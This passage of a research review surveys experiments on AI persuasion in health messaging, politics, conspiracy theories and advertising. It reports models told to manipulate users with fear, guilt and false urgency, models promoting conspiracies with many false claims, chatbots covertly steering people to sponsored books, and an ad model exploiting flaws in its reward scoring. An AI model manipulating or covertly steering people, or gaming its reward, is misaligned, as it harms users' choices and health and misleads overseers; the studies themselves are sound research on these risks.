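- a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change
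- a single AI-written message
- a patient information sheet by experts, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*
- an unrelated short story

GPT-4.1 powered the chatbot and wrote the single messages. All participants spent at least three minutes on their material, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within 12 months.

Compared with the short story, the chatbot raised the intention to have a stool test by 13.8 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the expert sheet by 7.5. For colonoscopy, a more invasive procedure, all three did better than the story, but neither the chatbot nor the AI message did better than the expert sheet. A persuasive message may convince someone to take a test at home without overcoming their reluctance to have a colonoscopy.

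The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. GPT-4.1 adapted its text to each person's age and gender, while everyone in the expert group read the same sheet, which was also slightly harder to read. The sheet summarised official recommendations and was meant more to inform patients than to persuade them. An expert who had the same information about each reader and was told to persuade them might have matched the AI. The trial did not track whether people went on to have a test.

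*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested three-minute chatbot conversations with parents about the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers, and concluded that well-designed public health material written by people may be at least as effective. Longer chatbot contact may have a larger effect. Sehgal and colleagues describe a two-week school programme in which a chatbot for parents tripled the number of children who got the HPV vaccine or an appointment for it. The comparison group received nothing, so the result shows that a chatbot can help, but not that it works better than a leaflet or a nurse.

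*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to write sombre and humorous 500-word messages about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. The experiment assigned 480 American smokers to read either one of these messages or a ChatGPT essay on how the tobacco plant grows. Those who read the smoking messages rated the risks higher, but did not have a significantly stronger intention to quit. The experiment did not include human-written messages about the same risks, so it does not show whether those would have worked better.

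### Many claims, delivered fast

The best-supported explanation for why AI is persuasive in conversation is the number of factual claims it makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 LLMs, using randomly assigned strategies, argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. LLMs told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

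Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, an LLM would gain about six points by making 20 more claims. But this is a correlation, and in a real conversation the twentieth extra claim may be weaker than the first.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI won through volume rather than special rhetorical skill. It is less clear why volume works. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that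 matters to a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

This explanation fits a chatbot better than an advertisement. A supplement video has room for only a few claims, and a picture of a young woman vaping on a rooftop contains none. An AI-written message can evidently work without a large amount of evidence. In the bowel cancer trial, the single AI messages relied more on social pressure, such as responsibility to one's family, than on facts, yet they raised interest in stool tests more than the expert sheet did.

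### Tailoring, stories and answering back

AI can adapt a message to each reader at almost no cost, but studies disagree about how much this helps. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some LLMs a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than one point. Sehgal and colleagues cite another experiment in which GPT-4, when given basic demographic information about the people it debated online, was better than human opponents at changing their minds. Researchers have also tested product advertisements matched to personality, as in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*.

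The disagreement may be partly due to format. An LLM in conversation already responds to what the other person writes, so a profile supplied beforehand may add little to what it would soon pick up. A one-off advertisement can't be adjusted this way, so tailoring it well in advance could matter more. The bowel cancer trial doesn't resolve this, because it had no generic AI messages to compare with the tailored ones.

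Nan suggests that stories can also make a message more convincing. An explanation that links causes and effects helps people fit separate facts into a coherent picture, which makes a false claim easier to remember and harder to correct. A seller might write that toxins build up in the liver, that a clogged liver makes you tired, and that a capsule flushes it clean. Each step seems to follow from the one before, but no evidence supports any of them. Nan also argues that fluent wording and technical terms make a text more believable, which would fit the results for GPT-3's tweets.

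These are proposals, and the political experiments give little support to the one about stories. In 2025, LLMs instructed to tell stories persuaded fewer people than LLMs instructed to give facts. In 2026, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information. But an anecdote about housing policy is a poor proxy for a patient's account of how her tumour vanished, so a false testimonial might still work better than these results imply.

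LLMs seem to be more persuasive in conversation than in fixed text, at least when people have definite views to argue about. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar results for conspiracy theories. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with an LLM reduced belief more than a fixed list of information did, by 5.6 points for theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and by 6.5 points for theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk.

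According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), earlier research found that conversations with a chatbot reduced false beliefs when the chatbot answered a person's own reasons with factual counterevidence. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence.

The bowel cancer trial, by contrast, found no clear advantage for its chatbot over a single message, though people spent an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot. The trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. A chatbot can rebut the arguments that conspiracy believers usually have, but people who haven't got round to a stool test may have no objections to rebut. The political conversations were also much longer than the 200-word messages, so some of their advantage may have come from extra information rather than the exchange itself.

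### Does it work as well for false messages?

There are good reasons to expect false messages to be less persuasive than true ones. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it, and many readers already know something about the subject. Spitale's respondents rejected about nine in ten false tweets. Some LLMs also refuse to argue for a falsehood or argue for it weakly.

Readers can't easily check a claim in the middle of a conversation, and an LLM can write false advice in the same style as true advice. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) used GPT-4 to write dialogues about exercise and mental health, all in the same format and at matching lengths. Some agreed with current neuroscience, while others used made-up ideas, such as "stress toxins" that muscles store and then release. Liars also have more material to choose from,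 because they can invent evidence as strong as their argument requires.

The political experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing inaccuracy. In the 2026 research, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the other person felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well. In the 2025 experiments, when a newer version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

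False claims do not seem to have made the LLMs more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information, it became no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful and deceptive persuasion in a quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

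| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over people was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer, though people arguing for the right answer already succeeded 85 per cent of the time, which left Claude less room to do better. Many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without any help, so the drop from 88.6 to 45.7 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong one overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth. Claude also became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders did not. Repeated contact may therefore give people some protection against an unreliable chatbot, but it would not protect a shopper who buys after seeing one advertisement.

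A fairer comparison starts with undecided people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. Every model except the third was allowed to lie.

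| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
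| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were allowed to lie, they were not consistently more persuasive arguing against conspiracy theories than for them. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour after talking to the standard GPT-4o. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than those against. But very large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

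Instructing GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely reduced its power to debunk them. Part of the drop occurred because the model started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories that researchers told it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The success of a false message therefore depends partly on which model the writer picks. The same is true of fake cancer cures, which some chatbots refuse to write.

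Accurate facts can still mislead. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief in it by about 11 points, probably because the LLM chose suggestive facts and left out context. Chesterfield's totals of physicians and pharmacists misled in much the same way, and a fact-checker who tests one sentence at a time would find little wrong with either.

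People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by fewer than 9 points with every model. People whom AI convinces of a false claim may therefore not share it, which would slow its spread, but they could still act on it.

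These experiments used quiz questions and conspiracy theories, and participants in the conspiracy experiments had chosen theories they were unsure about. Most people have heard about vaccines from doctors, relatives and the news, and many have firm views that a short conversation would be unlikely to change. A shopper who has never heard of moringa is more like Costello's undecided participants and would resist a false claim about it less.

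## Does AI-made advertising bring more clicks and purchases?

AI-made advertising gets more clicks than human-made advertising in some live campaigns and about the same number in others. There is less evidence on purchases. The largest effect so far comes from an experiment with e-books, in which LLMs told to promote certain titles in conversation nearly tripled the share of people who chose one of them. Most of these studies record what people did, unlike most trials of health messages, which record opinions or intentions. But the products were mostly ordinary ones, such as laptops, bank accounts and books.

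### How Meta trained an LLM on clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. The advertiser writes an advertisement, an LLM suggests other wordings, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained a model called AdLlama for this job. They began with a small Llama 2 model that Meta had already taught to imitate good rewrites of advertisements, then took these steps:

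1. They collected past advertisements for which a company had tried several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Since only the text differed, they could attribute any difference in clicks to the text.
2. They arranged these texts in about 7 million pairs and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as the better of the two.
3. They trained a second model, known as a reward model, to score any text so that the better one in each pair tended to score higher.
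4. They had AdLlama write new texts and the reward model score them. A training algorithm then adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring texts more likely, with penalties for long texts and for straying too far from the original model.
5. They chose a version from before the training had gone too far. With too much training, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant even as their scores rose, probably because AdLlama was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

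The reward model uses the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d) to convert the difference between two texts' scores, *d*, into the probability that the first text has the higher click-through rate. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the text with the higher rate about 57 per cent of the time, only a little better than guessing. But even a small advantage can be valuable to a company that shows advertisements billions of times.

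The published training formula rewards predicted clicks and does not measure whether a text is true. If false claims about a supplement had drawn more clicks in the past, this method would tend to favour similar claims, unless the advertiser or Meta's other checks stopped them.

### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built from. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with about 3.1 per cent for the others. That is a relative increase of 6.7 per cent, or about two extra clicks per thousand showings. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a true relative increase of anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

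Both groups had an AI tool, so the test shows that one LLM did better than another, not that AI beats a copywriter. Advertisers could also ignore the suggestions, and the CTR covered all their new advertisements meant to prompt an immediate response, including any they wrote themselves. The gap between the two models' own texts may therefore be larger than 6.7 per cent.

Some of the gain may also have come from the number of ad versions. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from.

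Jiang and colleagues measured clicks because purchases are much rarer, which makes sales data noisier. All the researchers work or have worked for Meta, which has an interest in showing that its advertising tools are effective.

### AI-made pictures

The largest comparison of AI-made and human-made pictures comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 it released a free tool that lets advertisers generate images. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared these images with pictures that advertisers had uploaded.

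Published figures from this research cover two datasets. The larger one includes all English-language advertisements active on the platform between 3 June and 15 August 2023. The smaller one is limited to cases in which an advertiser launched both AI-made and human-made images on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product.

| | Full dataset | Matched advertisements |
|---|---|---|
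| Advertisements | 305,121 | 4,633 |
| Advertisers | 7,074 | 202 |
| Impressions (times shown) | 16.4 billion | about 370 million |
| Clicks | 116 million | 2.5 million |
| CTR | 0.71% overall | 0.76% for AI-made images, 0.65% for human-made |

The comparison of 0.76 with 0.65 per cent is therefore based on 370 million impressions, not 16.4 billion. In a press release about the research, Taboola (2026) gives a third set of totals, more than 500 million impressions and 3 million clicks. These totals match neither dataset and may come from a later version of the analysis.

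The AI-made images' raw click-through rate (CTR) was about 17 per cent higher, but that figure combines different campaigns. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers click on an ad for a bank bonus and 0.5 per cent click on an ad for a laptop, whether a person or an AI made the image. If AI-made images appear mostly in the bank campaign, they will have a higher average CTR even though they are no better at attracting clicks.

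When Exner and colleagues compared images within the same campaign and launch date, AI-made images no longer had an advantage. After further controls for wording, visual features and the price of the advertising space, their best estimate was that AI-made images had a click-through rate about 4 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher.

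The researchers also asked five online raters to judge whether each image looked AI-made. AI-made images had an average click-through rate of 0.79 per cent if they looked human-made and 0.62 per cent if they looked AI-made. For human-made images, the rates were 0.67 per cent and 0.55 per cent respectively. In the controlled analysis, too, AI-made images did better than human-made ones only when they did not look artificial. The researchers did not randomly assign how artificial the images looked, so the convincing ones may have differed in other ways that the controls missed.

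This result gives sellers a commercial reason to hide their use of AI, and better image generators make this easier. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports that images from 2024 and 2025 models were more convincing in a smaller test, but people still recognised some as artificial.

For campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner's team also checked what share of people who clicked went on to buy. They found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made images, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain or a small loss.

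### Does an AI partner make better advertisements?

Taboola's advertisers chose when to use AI, whereas Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned it at random. They paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements each than people with a human partner. Independent raters preferred the text from human-AI teams but the pictures from all-human teams.

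The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, which drew 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. They found no baseline difference between the two kinds of team in click-through rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The click-through result is precise enough to make an AI advantage of more than about 4 per cent unlikely. But the all-human teams could also use an image generator, so the experiment compared AI partners with human ones and had no group without access to AI.

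Other live tests found clearer gains. In an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, AI-made images had a click-through rate of 0.98 per cent, against 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's work, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*. The researchers used a system that learned from live results to find the best AI-made images, so some of the gain may have come from that testing.

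In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) at Amazon report that LLM-written text raised the click-through rate of search advertisements by up to 9 per cent. The text was compared with generic templates that insert a search term into a stock sentence, which a competent copywriter could also have beaten. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that advertisements made entirely with AI had a 19 per cent higher click-through rate on Google's display network, while using AI to edit human designs brought no gain.

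### Matching advertisements to personality

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for a fictional phone, aimed at people high in either openness (curiosity and liking for new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). When 400 participants chose among two LLM-written and two human-written lines, 51.1 per cent picked one by the LLM, effectively a tie.

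Matching the LLM's text to personality helped when the trait was openness. People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among other people who saw the same text. With text matched to neuroticism, people high in that trait reported a lower intention to buy than others did (3.77 compared with 4.15), though the difference could be due to chance. Advertisements that play on worries may discourage people who worry a lot.

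In a second study, 800 people compared complete advertisements that were not matched to their personalities, and 59.1 per cent preferred the AI-made one. AI did best, at 63 per cent, when the advertisements appealed to expert authority, as advertisements with an invented doctor do. But participants saw only one pair of advertisements for each type of appeal, so the result could depend heavily on those designs. Neither study involved a real product or a purchase.

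### A salesperson in the chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether customers follow a chatbot's product recommendations, which the payday loan experiment did not test. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495.

The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so about 20 per cent of participants would have picked one by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

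| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, LLM told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, LLM told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

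People chose sponsored books about as often in a chat as on a search page, unless the researchers told the LLM to sell. The effect was similar for all five models. They rarely made up information, but they praised the sponsored books lavishly, described the other books flatly and added warnings about those other books. Conversations with more of these warnings were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although the researchers did not vary the tactics at random.

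"Sponsored" labels and a prior warning did not significantly reduce the effect. The drop of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance, but a real reduction of up to about 12 points would also fit the data. The group with labels also took part in a second study about two weeks after the first, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar to give up the book they had chosen, to test how much they valued it. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, so people whom an LLM had steered valued their books about as much as others did. But few people in any group can have wanted their book badly, since most preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

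The similar rates also mean that the LLMs changed which books people took without clearly increasing the number who wanted one. If 35 per cent of customers keep their book whatever they chose, the number of sponsored books kept per 100 customers rises from about 8 with search to 21 with active promotion, and the number of other books kept falls by the same amount. This would be very valuable to a publisher of sponsored books, even though the total would not change.

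### From impressions to profit

A small rise in CTR and a fall in production costs affect profit in different ways. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplement seller spends $1,000 making an advertisement and $10,000 showing it a million times. One per cent of showings lead to a click, 2 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, and each sale brings in $60 after the cost of the product and shipping. The second column adds AdLlama's 6.7 per cent gain in CTR, and the third assumes that AI cuts production costs by 90 per cent.

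| | Starting point | CTR up 6.7% | Production cost down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clicks | 10,000 | 10,670 | 10,000 |
| Sales (average) | 200 | 213.4 | 200 |
| Income after product costs | $12,000 | $12,804 | $12,000 |
| Cost of showing the advertisement | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of making it | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Profit | $1,000 | $1,804 | $1,900 |

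Either change nearly doubles the profit because the seller was barely making money before. Which change matters more depends on the number of impressions. Cheaper production would save $900 at any volume, while the higher CTR would add $8,040 with 10 million impressions and $80 with 100,000.

The gain from extra clicks also depends on how the platform charges. If the seller pays $1 per click instead of a fixed price, the 670 extra clicks cost $670 and leave only $134 of the $804. If none of the extra visitors buys, the seller loses $670. On X, Ju and Aral's advertisements cost an average of $7.53 per click. At that price, if 2 per cent of visitors buy, each sale would require about $377 of advertising, so neither AI improvement would make the advertising profitable for a product that earns $60 per sale.

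An affiliate who posts videos on TikTok for free doesn't pay for impressions, so making the videos may be the main expense. Cheap production then matters most, because one success can pay for many failures. Harry Chang, for example, says the liver video earned him $67,420. Small firms may also gain more from AI in other ways. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger benefits for smaller and newer sellers in field experiments in online retail, and Exner's team saw a similar pattern among Taboola's advertisers.

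### Why books and clicks say little about nicotine or medicines

Participants in the e-book experiment had already agreed to choose a book, and a bad choice would have had little consequence for them. The equivalent for nicotine would be an LLM steering a regular vaper from one brand to another, which might hardly affect their health. The experiment didn't test whether an LLM could persuade someone who doesn't vape to start. Company rules on advertising in chatbots might also keep nicotine brands out of such conversations.

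The effect could be smaller or larger for medicines than it was for books. Patients may need a prescription, worry about side effects or ask a pharmacist first, any of which could make them reconsider. But people may rely more on a confident recommendation when they can't judge a product for themselves, and someone who takes a capsule for their liver may never find out whether it works, whereas a reader can judge a novel after a few chapters. Salvi and colleagues did not test any health products and list health among the subjects for future research.

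The click studies also include few such products. About 4 per cent of the advertisers in Meta's test worked in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology. The most common categories among Taboola's matched advertisements were technology, personal finance, and home and garden.

Clicks also mean different things for different products. Many people might click on a headline about a miracle cancer cure out of curiosity or disbelief, so a high click-through rate could exaggerate the headline's influence. For addictive products such as vapes, click counts could understate the harm.

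## Does false or manipulative AI health content change what people do?

False health content sometimes changes what people do, but there is little direct evidence about content made with AI. In an experiment by Google DeepMind, a chatbot instructed to manipulate people changed which of two supplements they preferred, but did not clearly change how many would pay to try one. Human-made misinformation usually has small effects on people's plans and mixed effects on their actions. Even a small effect can matter when millions of people see the content, although multiplying the effect by the number of people who see it can greatly exaggerate the result.

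### A choice between two supplements

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people in conversation. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. The health experiments had 3,189 participants, who believed they were testing an AI-powered health platform:

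1. Participants picked a topic: sleep, digestion or inflammation.
2. They read about two supplements, both invented for the study. One was more effective but riskier. In the sleep version, for example, one tablet sent 90 per cent of users to sleep within 20 minutes but left 30 per cent groggy the next morning. The other took at least an hour and had few side effects.
3. They rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.
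4. They either chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with reviews that supposedly came from a focus group. Both the chat and the cards promoted one supplement over the other.
5. They rated their preference again.
6. They could give up some or all of a cash bonus for a trial of the supplement. A fifth of the bonus bought three days' supply, and the whole bonus bought seven.
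7. They could ask to consult a health adviser about the supplement they had chosen.

Gemini had a hidden goal in every chat, but its instructions came in two versions. One told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, creating false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions. The other gave it the same kind of goal but didn't mention these tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

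| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement (people who first preferred the other) | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Strongly increased their preference for it (everyone else) | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

When told to manipulate, Gemini changed more people's preferences than the cards did. The odds ratio for switching was 1.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.11 to 1.82. The odds ratio was 1.07 for consulting an adviser (0.87 to 1.32) and 1.16 for paying for a trial (0.87 to 1.53). Neither difference in behaviour was statistically significant. Both intervals include 1, the value for no difference, so chance could explain the results.

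The result for trials is consistent with anything from about one percentage point fewer people paying to about four points more. Four extra buyers in every hundred people would be valuable to a supplement seller. The other behaviour is weaker evidence of harm, because an adviser might well talk a customer out of a bad supplement.

### What the comparison measures

Each participant in the card group saw three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of its rival. Every group therefore received one-sided persuasion, so the experiment measures what a chatbot adds to it, not the total effect of persuasion. If only 5 per cent of people would have paid for a trial after reading the neutral descriptions, the cards and the manipulative chat would both have roughly doubled that rate, and the odds ratio between them would still be 1.16.

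A seller can also use AI to write reviews like those on the cards. A chatbot that does no better than fake reviews may still be part of an effective sales campaign.

The cards were most persuasive in the health task, where they won over 46.3 per cent of the people who started out on the other side, compared with 35.2 per cent in finance and 31.5 per cent in public policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the focus-group reviews on the health cards, such as a sleep review that began "Out cold in 15 minutes!", more appealing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards.

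Gemini also seems to have promoted supplements poorly. Participants found it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive about health than about the other two subjects. The researchers suggest that its safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. When it wasn't instructed to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

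The number of trials also doesn't show whether people switched supplements, because by the paper's description it counts people who paid to try whichever supplement they finally chose. Suppose Gemini persuades nine more people in every hundred to switch, and one of the nine pays to try the promoted supplement instead of its rival. The number of trials stays the same, but the switch would matter to that person if the promoted supplement had worse side effects. In the e-book experiment, too, LLMs changed which books people took without clearly increasing how many people wanted one.

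### Money, petitions and health

In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy. After talking to the manipulative Gemini, 62.3 per cent staked money, compared with 52.1 per cent after the cards (odds ratio 1.52, 1.28 to 1.81). Gemini also had a significant effect without instructions to manipulate (odds ratio 1.38).

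A chatbot can change a small decision about money, but manipulation may not be the reason. Talking through an investment may help people understand it better and feel more confident about it. The finance and health results also overlap too much to establish that health behaviour is harder to change than financial decisions. For example, both intervals include an odds ratio of 1.4.

Manipulative tactics did not reliably make the AI more persuasive either. The researchers counted these tactics only in the public policy conversations, where Gemini used them in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent when not. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, perhaps because people noticed and resented them. In the health task, the version told to manipulate was clearly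 better at switching people's preferences, but the researchers did not count tactics there, so it is unclear which ones worked.

Indian participants were more willing than British and American participants to pay for a supplement trial or consult an adviser, although their preferences strengthened less often. Ranking the countries by preferences alone would therefore have given the wrong order for behaviour.

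The experiment provides only limited evidence about harmful health content. Neither supplement existed, so nobody took anything, and neither was plainly the wrong choice. Replacing blood-pressure tablets with beetroot capsules would be a much bigger step. The study also tested only written conversations in which the AI itself did the persuading, not AI-made advertisements, deepfakes or videos of invented doctors.

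Each participant had just one conversation, whereas many people consult the same chatbot for months. They might learn to distrust a bad one, but only if they find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people AI assistants that were always right or always wrong on questions about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the always-right one. Without such feedback, which few supplement buyers get, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time.

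### Acting without a change of mind

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions and assumes that actions will follow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested that assumption with 14,779 adults in the UK. An LLM spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant in the main groups to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

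These conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. DeepMind's policy task also offered participants a petition that wasn't real, and the manipulative Gemini raised willingness to sign by about seven points. DeepMind's effect may be smaller partly because its comparison group read one-sided cards instead of chatting about a neutral topic.

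The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first study, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7 points. Because every strategy worked fairly well, the results varied little, and a modest link between opinion and action could have gone undetected.

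Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. A comparable health case would be a parent who has long distrusted a vaccine but still has an appointment for it, then cancels because of an AI-made video. A survey of beliefs would show no effect.

Signing a petition is free and takes a couple of minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues list vaccination and dieting among the behaviours that still need testing. They also had to pay people to complete the conversations, and a seller would have to get people's attention in some other way.

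### What human-made misinformation does

Experiments with human-made falsehoods give only a rough idea of what AI-made ones might do, although AI-written messages are often about as convincing.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021). In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public in the UK or the US, researchers randomly assigned people in both countries to see either five social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccines or factual information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, relative to the factual information.

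A six-point drop in certainty could matter a great deal to a vaccination campaign, but it does not mean that six people in a hundred refused a vaccine, because someone who is no longer certain may still get vaccinated. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, also cautioned that the study could not reproduce a real social media platform, according to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. On a real feed, people scroll past many posts without reading them and see replies that contradict the ones they do read.

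Greene and Murphy (2021) found smaller and less consistent effects in *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*. They showed invented news stories about COVID-19 to 3,746 people and asked what they planned to do over the following months. One story suggested that coffee might protect against the virus, and another that chilli peppers might ease the symptoms. A third accused drug companies of hiding a vaccine's side effects. The fourth linked the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm notorious for misusing Facebook data.

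The stories affected some intentions slightly and others not at all. Ciara Greene writes in Nieman Lab (2021) that people who read about the app were 5 per cent less willing to download it. She argues that intentions are still worth measuring, because someone who doesn't intend to change is unlikely to do so.

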